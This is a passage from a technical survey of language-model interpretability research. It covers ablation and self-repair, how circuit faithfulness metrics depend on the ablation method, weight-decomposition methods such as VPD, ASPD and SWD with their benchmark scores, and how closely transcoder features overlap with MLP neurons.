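Real language models also contain backups. When researchers removed some heads from GPT-2, others took over. The researchers suspected this was due to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's preferred next word.

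Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred word's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The removed layer's direct contribution predicted this compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. If a layer adds 10 to a logit in the intact network and later layers restore 7 of that after its removal, ablation gives the layer an importance of only 3, which is how much the network depends on it.

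Ablating a component can also have a weak effect for two different reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with an output that is the sum of x and a later part's response. In the first case, the later part always writes −x, so the output is 0 with or without x. In the second, it writes nothing while x is present and writes x's value when x is removed. Removing x has no effect in either case, although x contributes nothing to the intact network's output in the first and all of it in the second.

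Cancellation also occurs when no component has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. If both contributions have the same length, −0.2 means that the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

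The models seem to learn this during training. In OLMo 7B, an open language model, there was no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training, but it had appeared by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so it can't explain the ablation results on GPT-2.

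Self-correction could help explain why circuits grow under adversarial masks. An adversarial search can remove the components that correct an error while keeping the ones that produce it, so a robust circuit has to include both, whereas a fixed mask can drop them together. Whether VPD's small model corrects itself in this way is a separate question.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the replacement

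Researchers who publish circuits usually test them by replacing activations outside the circuit instead of removing weights. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six further decisions that this replacement requires: how finely to divide the network (from whole layers down to single directions), whether to replace a part's output everywhere or only along certain connections, what to replace it with, at which word positions to replace it, whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. No two of seven earlier studies made the same set of choices.

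Miller and colleagues retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which an earlier team had identified by hand for the sentences about two people. The circuit's score is the difference between its logits for the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's difference. The original test gave 87%. Other reasonable ways of running the test gave scores above 100%, meaning that the difference is larger in the circuit than in the full model, or below 0%, meaning that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. Replacing connections instead of whole outputs raised the score, while replacing activations at every word position lowered it. The original hypothesis specifies both connections and positions, and the test that follows it most closely gave a median score well above 100%.

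The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model scores the right name 4 logits above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 logit above on another, while the circuit scores it 2 logits above on both. Averaging these differences first and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. On the real circuit, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. Individual prompts varied widely, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit and model agree poorly on many sentences.

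The choice of replacement can change which circuit is correct, as well as its score. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler instead of training, so its algorithm was known. At every position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies an attention head only with word positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves that information intact, so the circuit can omit the connection, but it has to include it under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network and a similar one, but all three were perfect once the reference circuit was defined with the same kind of ablation as the search.

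Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation helps define the task. For the sentences about two people, zero ablation tests both how the model comes to output a name at all and how it selects the right one, while mean ablation tests only the selection.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight components can be removed without choosing a replacement activation. Removing one still sets its contribution to zero, however, and this can affect how important it looks. In the bracket prediction, removing all but one of the last attention layer's output components lowered the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498, while removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this component mainly keeps activations at their usual size. If its contribution is nearly constant, replacing it with its mean would preserve that contribution, and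 the component would look unimportant.

To avoid an arbitrary replacement, optimal ablation sets a part's activation to the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the part's mean activation. On average, a random replacement does at least as much damage as the best constant. Adversarial masking is the opposite extreme, since it searches for the combination that does the most damage.

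Optimal ablation, the lenient rule, makes small circuits look much better. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, tested on the sentences about two people, the lowest loss under optimal ablation was 32% below the lowest under counterfactual ablation, 62% below mean ablation and 88% below resample ablation. The hand-made circuit also compared better with its alternatives under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-made one, whereas under the other rules automatic searches found circuits with fewer connections and losses 84% to 85% lower.

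Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, since the hand-made circuit came from careful study and probably contains the important parts. Someone who doubts that circuit could take the same numbers as a sign that the rule is too lenient. A constant can't carry information about which names are in a sentence, but a constant trained on one task can encode what all the task's prompts have in common. A circuit that relies on such constants may therefore leave out the mechanism that recognizes the kind of sentence.

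The constants also depend on which other parts are removed, so Li and Janson train them together with the circuit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, simplifies this by training one constant for each part in advance, for at most 1,000 steps, and reusing it throughout the search.

### Are published circuits unfaithful?

Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the fault they found probably affects any circuit search that doesn't use adversarial masks, which includes a large share of published work. Several well-known methods learn a mask and then use that same mask as the ablation, much like the pruning that left six components.

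Whether this undermines a published circuit depends on the claim the circuit is used to support. The six components are enough to make the model predict "her", however badly they do under attack. They also recover "her" on "The lady lost her crown", although the probability there falls to 0.275 under random masks. This may be enough to show that a model can get a pronoun from the subject's gender, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model plays no part. A safety argument would often need that stronger claim.

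Failure under attack can be misleading too. To push the probability of "her" from 0.895 to below 0.0005, a search has to lower the word's logit by nearly 10 relative to the other words. A missing mechanism could explain a drop that large, but so could the combined noise of many irrelevant components. The test of the whole decomposition guards against this by sharing the search's settings across many texts, but that offers little protection when the target is one word in one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a description can be mostly faithful even if it fails on rare, finely tuned combinations of ablations. The failure of the six-component circuit is therefore weaker evidence of a missing mechanism than the bracket result, which needed only an ordinary removal.

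Hadad and colleagues offer a test that is stricter than sampling but still excludes impossible combinations of activations. The activations outside the circuit may take any values that the network could produce together on some input in a continuous range. If r and s cancel on every such input, they also cancel in every permitted replacement, so the main part alone passes. To check a circuit, they join it to a copy of the full network and use verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. On vision models, they found that even infinitesimal perturbations could break circuits chosen by sampling. This result supports the criticism of published methods without relying on VPD's masks, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of circuits in language models.

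For language models, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for pairs of real inputs on which known circuits do worst. In each pair, one input supplied the replacement activations for the other. In a task about documenting code, the full model correctly predicted the next argument name, "node", while the circuit's top choice was "file", a name from the input that supplied the replacements. The circuit for comparing years did better. On the worst pair found, which asked when a dispute that began in 1694 ended, the model and the circuit both ranked "95" first.

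## Weight components matched to features in models of up to eight billion parameters

VPD learns weight components without a feature dictionary, so researchers have to measure any overlap with features afterwards. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai did this in September 2026 for three pretrained language models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Their paper, *Weights Read and Write Features*, also introduces Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which learns features and weight components together. ASPD's components resemble features much more closely than VPD's do, but ASPD builds part of that resemblance into training and drops two rules that tie VPD's components to the network's weights.

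### One code for features and components

ASPD links components to features by making each component share a single number with one feature. An alternative would be to switch off each component, measure the change in every later feature, and favour decompositions in which each component affects only a few features. With 36,864 components and as many features, that would take about 1.4 billion measurements at every training step.

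Let x be the input to a weight matrix W, and r the residual stream at the same token position. For most matrices, r is the stream just before the block. For an attention output matrix, it is the stream just after the block. An encoder turns r into a sparse code z with about 32 entries above zero, and ASPD uses the code twice:

r̂ = Σ z_c d_c  and  ŷ = Σ [z_c > 0] (v_c · x) u_c

The first sum is an ordinary SAE, in which feature c has direction d_c. In the second, the bracket is 1 when feature c is active and 0 otherwise, so the feature switches on a rank-one component that reads v_c and writes u_c. Leaving out minor terms, training minimizes the error in both sums:

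loss = ‖r − r̂‖² + ‖Wx − ŷ‖²

The second term measures error at the matrix's output, whereas VPD measures it at the model's final prediction, so VPD's training signal must pass back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues say their method works in larger models because of this local error signal and the link to activation features.

The loss doesn't require the components to add up to W, or require inactive components to be removable in any combination. The two-neuron layer from earlier, where W turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), shows why this matters. ASPD could give that layer the same three features as an SAE, for a alone, b alone and both, with these components:

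- a alone: reads a, writes (1, 1)
- b alone: reads b, writes (1, −1)
- both: reads a + b, writes (1, 0)

Each kind of input activates exactly one component, and the loss is zero. But this network has no component for "both" under the removal rule. The three components add up to (2a + 2b, a − b), so the first neuron gets twice its correct value. Subtracting the "both" component from W deletes that neuron and makes the output wrong on every input, including those where the component is inactive under ASPD.

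### The transcoder as a weight decomposition

ASPD turns into a transcoder after three changes: drop the SAE's error term, let the encoder read x instead of r, and use the same vector v_c to switch the component on and to do its reading. Leaving out offsets, the component is then on whenever v_c · x is positive, and it contributes

[v_c · x > 0] (v_c · x) u_c = ReLU(v_c · x) u_c

This is what a transcoder feature adds if its encoder row is v_c and its decoder column is u_c. Cao and colleagues therefore classify the transcoder as a parameter decomposition method and call this version PD Transcoder. It approximates a single matrix, whereas an ordinary transcoder approximates a whole MLP.

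The classification relies on a loose sense of "parameter decomposition". A transcoder's rank-one matrices don't have to add up to W, so they are not pieces of the weights by Bushnaq and colleagues' stricter definition. The equations are still useful for comparing the methods. A transcoder uses the same vector to determine when a component is on and to read the input. ASPD uses a separate vector for each, so a component can be on while v_c · x is negative. VPD uses a separate network to determine when a component is on, and adds the requirements on how components sum and what happens when they are removed.

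### Scores on three models

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each model with each method, using two billion tokens of text. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each matrix to avoid judging ASPD by its own features.

The matching test paired each component with the SAE feature it affects most, as estimated from how strongly the component contributes when the feature is active and how well its writing direction lines up with the feature's encoder row. A language model then compared nine passages that activate the component with nine that activate the feature, and gave 3 points if the meanings seemed similar, 2 if it was unsure and 1 if they seemed different. The matching score is the average for 200 pairs minus the average for random pairs, so chance level is 0 and the score cannot exceed 2.

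For the editing test, they chose a target feature, deleted from W the components that affect it most, and calculated the target's share of the total change in all features. The table gives that share relative to the share after deleting the same number of random components.

| Model and matrix | Method | Matching (chance 0) | Intruder test (chance 0.2) | Editing (chance 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
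| GPT-2 small, MLP input | ASPD | 1.02 | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| | PD Transcoder | 0.94 | 0.54 | 3.0 |
| | VPD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | ASPD | 0.30 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| | PD Transcoder | 0.27 | 0.29 | 4.3 |
| | VPD | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | ASPD | 0.61 | 0.57 | 6.7 |
| | PD Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| | VPD | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.9 |

ASPD and PD Transcoder match the independent features about equally well. VPD's matching score is clearly above chance on GPT-2 and slightly above it on Qwen, but its intruder scores on the two larger models are no better than guessing. Its components for Gemma are also highly redundant. The sets of tokens that activate two components overlap by 44% on average, compared with 3% for ASPD. These scores can't be used to tell how the overlap changes with model size, because they come from a different kind of matrix in each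 model.

A high matching score means that a judge finds the passages similar, which is weaker agreement than having the same direction or the same activity on every token. Several components can match one feature. The test starts from the components, so it can't measure how many features have no matching component.

The editing scores are less impressive in absolute terms. On Qwen, the target feature received 5.3% of the total change with ASPD and 5.0% with PD Transcoder, so about 95% of the change fell on other features. ASPD's relative score is much higher mostly because its random deletions affected the target less. The test also counts side effects only at tokens where a target feature is active, so it would miss most of the damage from deleting the "both" component in the two-neuron layer. That deletion also breaks the output for a alone and b alone.

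### How much of the match comes from training

An ASPD component is active exactly when a feature of the residual stream is active, so its good intruder scores come largely from the dictionary. The matching scores are more informative, because the SAE used for scoring was trained separately and ASPD's loss doesn't directly require a component to write something with the same meaning as the feature that activates it. The result shows that features can describe what a matrix does fairly well, but it doesn't show that a decomposition made without features would divide the weights in the same way.

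This doubt is greater because the encoder reads the residual stream, which also carries information that the matrix ignores. Cao and colleagues chose the stream because components became less varied when the encoder read the matrix's own input. They assume that features for the ignored information will have very small components, which would limit the problem Apollo Research described of finding features in the activations that the model does not use.

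They also tested the two missing rules by adding each one to PD Transcoder. The table shows the effect on the intruder test.

| Version of PD Transcoder | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| With a penalty if the components don't add up to W | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| With random removals of inactive components | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The components may look like features only because they are free to depart from the weights. On Qwen, the penalty on the sum also cut the matching score from 0.64 to 0.22, though on GPT-2 the score rose from 0.94 to 1.14. Alternatively, the removal rule may not suit a transcoder. Cao and colleagues could not adapt VPD's adversarial search to it and used only random removals. Dropping the rules from a version of VPD didn't consistently help either. Without the removal rule, its intruder score fell from 0.43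 to 0.28 on GPT-2 and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 on the larger models. Cao and colleagues still think the removal rule is valuable because it discourages feature splitting, but they don't know whether components that satisfy it can be found in practice.

A competing team reported VPD's low scores, although it also tried several settings more favourable to VPD. When the team counted only importances above 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, VPD scored 0.53 on GPT-2, about the same as PD Transcoder, but only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Adding ASPD's local error term as well raised the Gemma and Qwen scores to 0.38 and 0.34. Adjusting the sparsity penalty during training made no real difference.

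The larger concern is that they decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of their model's matrices together. A single matrix among hundreds may affect the final prediction so little that VPD's training signal gives almost no information about how to divide it. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested VPD on one GPT-2 matrix. The original version never became accurate enough to compare with other methods, but a version with a local error term did. Both tests suggest that VPD as published works poorly on single matrices in larger models. How well it would work on all of a large model's matrices at once is unknown, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect it to need improvement at larger scales.

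VPD is the only method in the comparison that finds its components without a sparse code for activations, so its scores are the best evidence of whether weight components and features match when found independently. Its score of 0.31 on GPT-2 suggests a modest overlap. Its scores on the larger models are weak evidence either way, because components with no apparent meaning can't match a feature's meaning.

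### A circuit made of heads

GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification allows a more detailed comparison, because researchers have divided it into heads, directions inside heads, and ASPD components. In this task, the model should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified the heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen connections. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names. Starting from the model's prediction and working backwards, they found 26 heads in seven classes, which carry out three main steps:

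1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads register that the name has appeared before. Induction heads do this with the help of previous-token heads earlier in the model.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the last word and reduce later heads' attention to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

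The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the backups took over and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing later heads either the name to avoid or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by constructing sentences in which only one of them changed. Both had an effect, but position mattered more. The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in outputs from these heads that indicated the wrong position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, compared with less than 8% for outputs with different names at the same positions.

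The head-level account is incomplete. The effects of removing certain sets of heads differed between the circuit and the full model by up to 87% of the original preference. These sets included heads from several classes, so the classes may not be the right units for explaining how the model compensates for damage.

### Directions inside a head

A head's query and key matrices affect attention only through their product, which has rank 64 in GPT-2 small. SVD splits this product into 64 rank-one pieces. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used pieces of this kind to study the circuit's heads. They found that an S-inhibition head communicates with a name mover mainly through a single piece, in both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. This supports the connection found with path patching and narrows it from a whole head to one direction.

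In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used singular vectors to trace the circuit from 256 prompts without any patching. Of the heads they found, 52% belonged to an earlier published circuit, and they found 69% of the heads in that circuit. They also confirmed that the model has redundant paths for the task. The two methods therefore overlap on much of the circuit but give it different boundaries.

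In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) asked how many singular directions the task needs. They gave every direction in GPT-2's heads and MLPs a mask between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible. About 9% of the directions were enough to match the original model's answer on 77% of prompts. The highest masks tended to be in the name movers and other heads in the known circuit, but in most heads only a few directions had high masks.

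They then examined name mover 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero). One of its directions mostly attends to the first token of any text. A second gives names positive scores, averaging 3.5, and gives verbs such as "went" and "gave" negative scores, averaging −4.4. A third gives high scores to names, especially on their first mention. For example, "Kevin" scored 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second. "Name mover" describes what the whole head does on this task, but none of these directions does it alone.

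In another name mover, head 9.9, repeated names score 2.3 points lower on average than first mentions along one direction. Ahmad and colleagues compare this to the function of the S-inhibition heads. The earlier account, in which S-inhibition heads act by changing the name movers' queries, could still hold if this direction is where head 9.9 receives their signal. Patching the S-inhibition heads and measuring the change along this direction would show whether it is.

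A direction can also have an obvious meaning without contributing to the task. Ahmad and colleagues found an example in sentences ending in "isn't he" or "isn't she". One strong direction in the last layer pushes the output towards words such as "her" and "herself", but its mask is almost zero. It responds about equally to sentences about men and women, with average values of 0.76 and 0.77, so it can't help the model choose between the pronouns.

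For directions that do distinguish the two genders, the researchers replaced each response with its average for the opposite gender. This flipped 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" but 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of the directions raised these figures to 100% and 67%. The directions therefore affect the choice of pronoun, but at normal strength they have much less effect on "she" predictions.

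Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to correspond to separate mechanisms, and that the computation may be spread over many weaker directions.

### ASPD components in the same circuit

Unlike SVD, ASPD can use more components than a matrix has dimensions, and they don't have to be at right angles to each other. Cao and colleagues trained it on all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 components per matrix, and studied the sentence about Mary and John. The table covers one head from each of five classes.

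| Head | Role found by patching | Main ASPD components |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous word | Query for words that follow a name, key for names, output for words that follow names such as John or James |
| 3.0 | Attends from a repeated word to its first use | Query and key for "John", output for repeated names and words |
| 5.5 | Attends from a repeated word to the word after its first use | Query for names, key for words that follow a name, output for repeated sequences |
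| 8.6 | Reduces later attention to the repeated name | Query for prepositions, key for names (stronger when repeated), outputs that suppress certain names or favour male or female pronouns |
| 9.6 | Attends to the remaining name and copies it | Queries for prepositions and for contexts around a name, key for names, outputs that predict a male or female name |

The components confirm the route between the heads. The outputs of heads 3.0 and 5.5 are among the strongest inputs to head 8.6, which feeds the queries of head 9.6. Cao and colleagues also deleted each head's main query and key components from GPT-2's weights. The expected attention pattern weakened every time, and in head 5.5 it disappeared. This is good evidence that the components capture something in the actual weights. However, the deletions tested where the heads attend, not whether the model still predicted "Mary".

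The agreement is less independent than it looks, because the researchers looked for components in the heads already identified in the head-level circuit. They assigned an output component to a head if at least a quarter of the component's reading direction came from that head, so some of these components may also belong to other heads. With VPD, by contrast, previous-token attention involved several heads at once. A search that started from ASPD's components instead of the known circuit might find similar cases here.

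The two accounts differ at the last step. According to Wang and colleagues, head 9.6, a name mover, copies whichever name it attends to. When they simulated full attention to one name at a time, every name mover put that name among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time. Cao and colleagues found no component for "Mary". ASPD's most influential value component in the head represents "female", and it raises an output component that predicts a female name and lowers one that predicts a male name.

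This is probably a gap in the decomposition rather than a discovery about the head. In a sentence about Mary and John, gender alone is enough to tell the names apart, so a component for gender looks important, but it would not help with Mary and Susan. The original study drew its names at random, so many pairs must have shared a gender, and GPT-2 still gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. Gender may contribute to the prediction, but the head must also carry information about the specific name.

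Using a single sentence creates a similar problem for head 8.6. None of the components listed for it represents a position, although patching showed that position matters more than the name. Within one sentence, "avoid John" and "avoid the third word after 'When'" have the same effect, so the analysis can't distinguish them. Cao and colleagues did not study the sentences with three unrelated names that the earlier team used as a comparison. They also found several components that all seemed to mean "word after a name", although only a few mattered. They could not tell whether these components had different functions or resulted from feature splitting.

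Outside this circuit, they found components that read one feature and write another. In the layer-7 MLP, an input component reads features for news organizations such as NBC and Fox. It interacts most strongly with an output component that writes to features for news, papers and tabloids. The components describe how the MLP maps the first set of features to the second, while a dictionary for one point in the stream would list only one of the sets.

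### Sparse connections instead of sparse use

VPD and ASPD look for weight components that the model uses on few inputs. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, instead looks for components with few connections. It approximates a weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

SWD fits A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of real activations, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries in A and B. Column i of A and row i of B form one rank-one unit, which is active on every input. It reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates.

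This takes little data, since SWD doesn't have to learn when each unit is needed. On an MLP output matrix in GPT-2, SWD reached a low error after a few thousand tokens, while a transcoder and a version of VPD needed about a million. On single matrices in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, SWD again needed less than 1% of the data.

To compare circuits, they ranked each method's parts by estimated effect on a task, then set either the selected parts or all the others to their mean activations. They compared only replacements that predicted text almost equally well. On four tasks, including indirect object identification, SWD needed fewer connections than the transcoder or the VPD variant to preserve or damage the behaviour to a given degree.

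This measure favours SWD, which limits connections by design. A transcoder feature usually connects to every input and output coordinate. To check whether factoring the matrix was enough by itself, Yan and colleagues tested SVD and a random factorization, both of which reproduced W exactly. Both needed more connections than SWD, so SWD's advantage comes from its sparse connections. But the count depends on the choice of coordinates, which is largely arbitrary in the residual stream. Rotating the stream could make a unit that writes to a few coordinates write to all of them.

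The result for indirect object identification also concerns a different part of the model from the circuit of attention heads. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 still performed the task well when they removed any one MLP except the first. In a test on one matrix of the layer-8 MLP, a small set of units can therefore appear to preserve the behaviour because the rest of the model produces most of it. Measuring the damage from removing the units gives better evidence of what they contribute.

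SWD also departs from the original weights. When A and B had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, the difference between AB and W was 41.5% of the size of W. Fitting the weights directly, without any text, reduced this to 36.6% but made the model's predictions worse. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices in GPT-2's attention and MLP blocks at once, the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. But that training optimized text prediction rather than closeness to GPT-2, so it is less clear that the resulting units are parts of the original model.

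In a small check of what the units mean, the researchers looked at six that ranked highly for a task about comparing years. Four of them seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. The researchers don't claim that SWD's units are unique, since the units can change with the sample of text, the starting point and the number of connections allowed.

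## MLP neurons and transcoder features in the same layers

An MLP neuron, like a weight component, reads one direction and writes another, but finding it requires no training. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked whether transcoders find new parts of an MLP or mostly rediscover its neurons. They compared 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons in the same layers. Many features were close copies of single neurons, and in later layers these copies often produced more than half of all feature activations.

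### When a feature counts as a neuron

The models in the comparison have gated MLPs, in which a neuron reads two directions instead of one. Its activation is

a = φ(g) u,  where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

When g is large and positive, φ(g) is almost equal to g, so a is roughly gu. The neuron is then most sensitive to changes along u w_gate + g w_up. This direction is about w_up + w_gate when u is close to g, and about w_up − w_gate when u is close to −g. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split each neuron into two parts, one for positive activations and one for negative, that write in opposite directions. The 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 parts.

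They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both of its directions match the same neuron. The feature's encoder row must have a cosine similarity above a threshold with one of the neuron's two input directions, and its decoder column must exceed the same threshold with the neuron's output direction. The threshold is 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others. Chance can't explain matches this close, because two random directions in the 2,560-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 3 4B nearly always have a cosine similarity between −0.1 and 0.1.

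In most of the transcoders, neuron features form a separate cluster, but its edge falls at a cosine anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose match, as Li's formula for comparing two features shows.

A neuron and a feature with matching directions aren't necessarily active together, so Shabalin and Piotrowski checked activity separately. From seven layers of Gemma 3 4B, they took 301 neuron-feature pairs with closely matching output directions, whether or not the input directions matched. In the typical pair, the neuron's activation predicted when the feature would be active with a score of 0.977, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 29% of the pairs scored below 0.7. Most of these had mismatched input directions, which a rule based only on output directions would miss.

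A neuron feature is also more selective than its neuron. In layer 22 of the same model, the median feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. A neuron counted as active when it ranked among the 32 strongest in the layer.

### How much the two divisions overlap

The table covers one family of transcoders, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. The first two columns of figures come from a layer two-thirds of the way through each model and use a threshold of 0.6. The last two are averages over half of the model's layers and use a threshold of 0.7.

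| Model | Neuron features in the dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

A small part of the dictionary can produce most of the activations because neuron features are, on average, more than ten times as active as the others.

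The overlap seems to grow with model size. Much of the growth measured in the dictionary occurs because larger models have more neurons for features to copy. The number of neurons per layer rises from 6,912 to 21,504, while all four dictionaries have about 262,000 features per layer. The growth measured in activations is less certain. It is steady at two-thirds depth, but the averages for the second half of the models show no clear trend.

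In the second half of the model, neuron features produced 14% to 59% of activations across all 13 transcoders, and more than half in seven of them. In the first half, they produced 10% to 46%. Overlap was lowest in the very first layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the share started near zero and passed 50% about halfway through the model.

We can also count how many neurons have a matching feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders of several sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, 78% of the neurons had at least one feature that matched their output direction at a threshold of 0.7. The share rose to 93% with 256,000 features and was no higher with a million. When the input direction also had to match, the 256,000-feature transcoder contained about 14,200 neuron features, fewer than the 20,480 parts available.

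Neuron features can also carry a specific computation. An earlier study traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same computation in three transcoders for that layer, and the only features with strong effects were those that matched these neurons. Removing their contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Features with no matching neuron

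A feature that matches no neuron could still describe something the MLP does, such as a computation spread over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each output of a layer changes when each input changes slightly. Comparing Jacobians can show that a replacement matches a layer's outputs but computes them differently. A layer that doubles a number and a lookup table that stores the doubled values agree on every stored input, but the layer's slope is 2 and the table's is 0.

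For a transcoder, the Jacobian at a given token is a sum over the active features,

J = Σ d eᵀ

where e is a feature's encoder row and d its decoder column. Each active feature therefore contributes a rank-one matrix, as a weight component does. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that of the real MLP. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other active features together reached only about 0.05. In late layers of the larger Gemma models too, the neuron features accounted for almost all of the agreement.

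The neuron features score well partly because a feature that shares both directions with a neuron must resemble that neuron's term in the Jacobian. The low score of the other features is more informative, because it suggests that they help reproduce the MLP's outputs without following how the MLP computes them. However, the Jacobian describes only small changes to the input, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether removing a feature has the effect that the transcoder predicts.

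They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features whose encoder and decoder directions both recurred at 0.7. Most of the transcoders used TopK, but some used JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold.

| Transcoder for layer 22 | Features that recur | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 8,100 |
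| TopK, 256,000 features | 20,400 | 14,200 |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 11,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | 13,000 |

In the small TopK dictionary, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features were neuron features. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger added only about 12,000 recurring features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that transcoders learn little reliably besides neurons.

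The JumpReLU result doesn't fit this conclusion. At most a fifth of the 67,000 recurring features in that dictionary can be neuron features, and the researchers don't know what the others are. This exception matters because 12 of the 13 public transcoders in their comparison use JumpReLU.

The starting weights may explain the difference. In TopK training, features without a matching neuron stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, so two runs that start with different directions will end with different ones. Features with a matching neuron ended almost at right angles to their starting directions. In the one JumpReLU run that allowed this comparison, most active features turned a long way, whether or not they had a matching neuron.

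Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized a TopK transcoder's encoder with the neurons' input directions. Training reached the same loss sooner, and the share of features whose encoder similarity to some neuron exceeded 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%. Transcoders with the same loss can therefore differ in how closely they match the neurons, so the overlap found in a public transcoder depends partly on how its developers trained it.

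### Word pairs

Transcoders do represent some things that no single neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they searched the first six layers for the feature or neuron that best separated passages containing the pair from passages containing only one of the words. Then they checked whether the passage that most strongly activated that feature or neuron contained the pair.

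| Model and parts | Strongest passage contains the pair |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, TopK transcoder trained at several sizes at once | 21.7% |

The two Qwen transcoders separated the passages about equally well, so training choices strongly affect whether a feature is dedicated to one pair.

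A simple classifier using eight of Gemma's neurons instead of one scored between 0.98 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Information about the pairs is spread over neurons that respond more strongly to other things.

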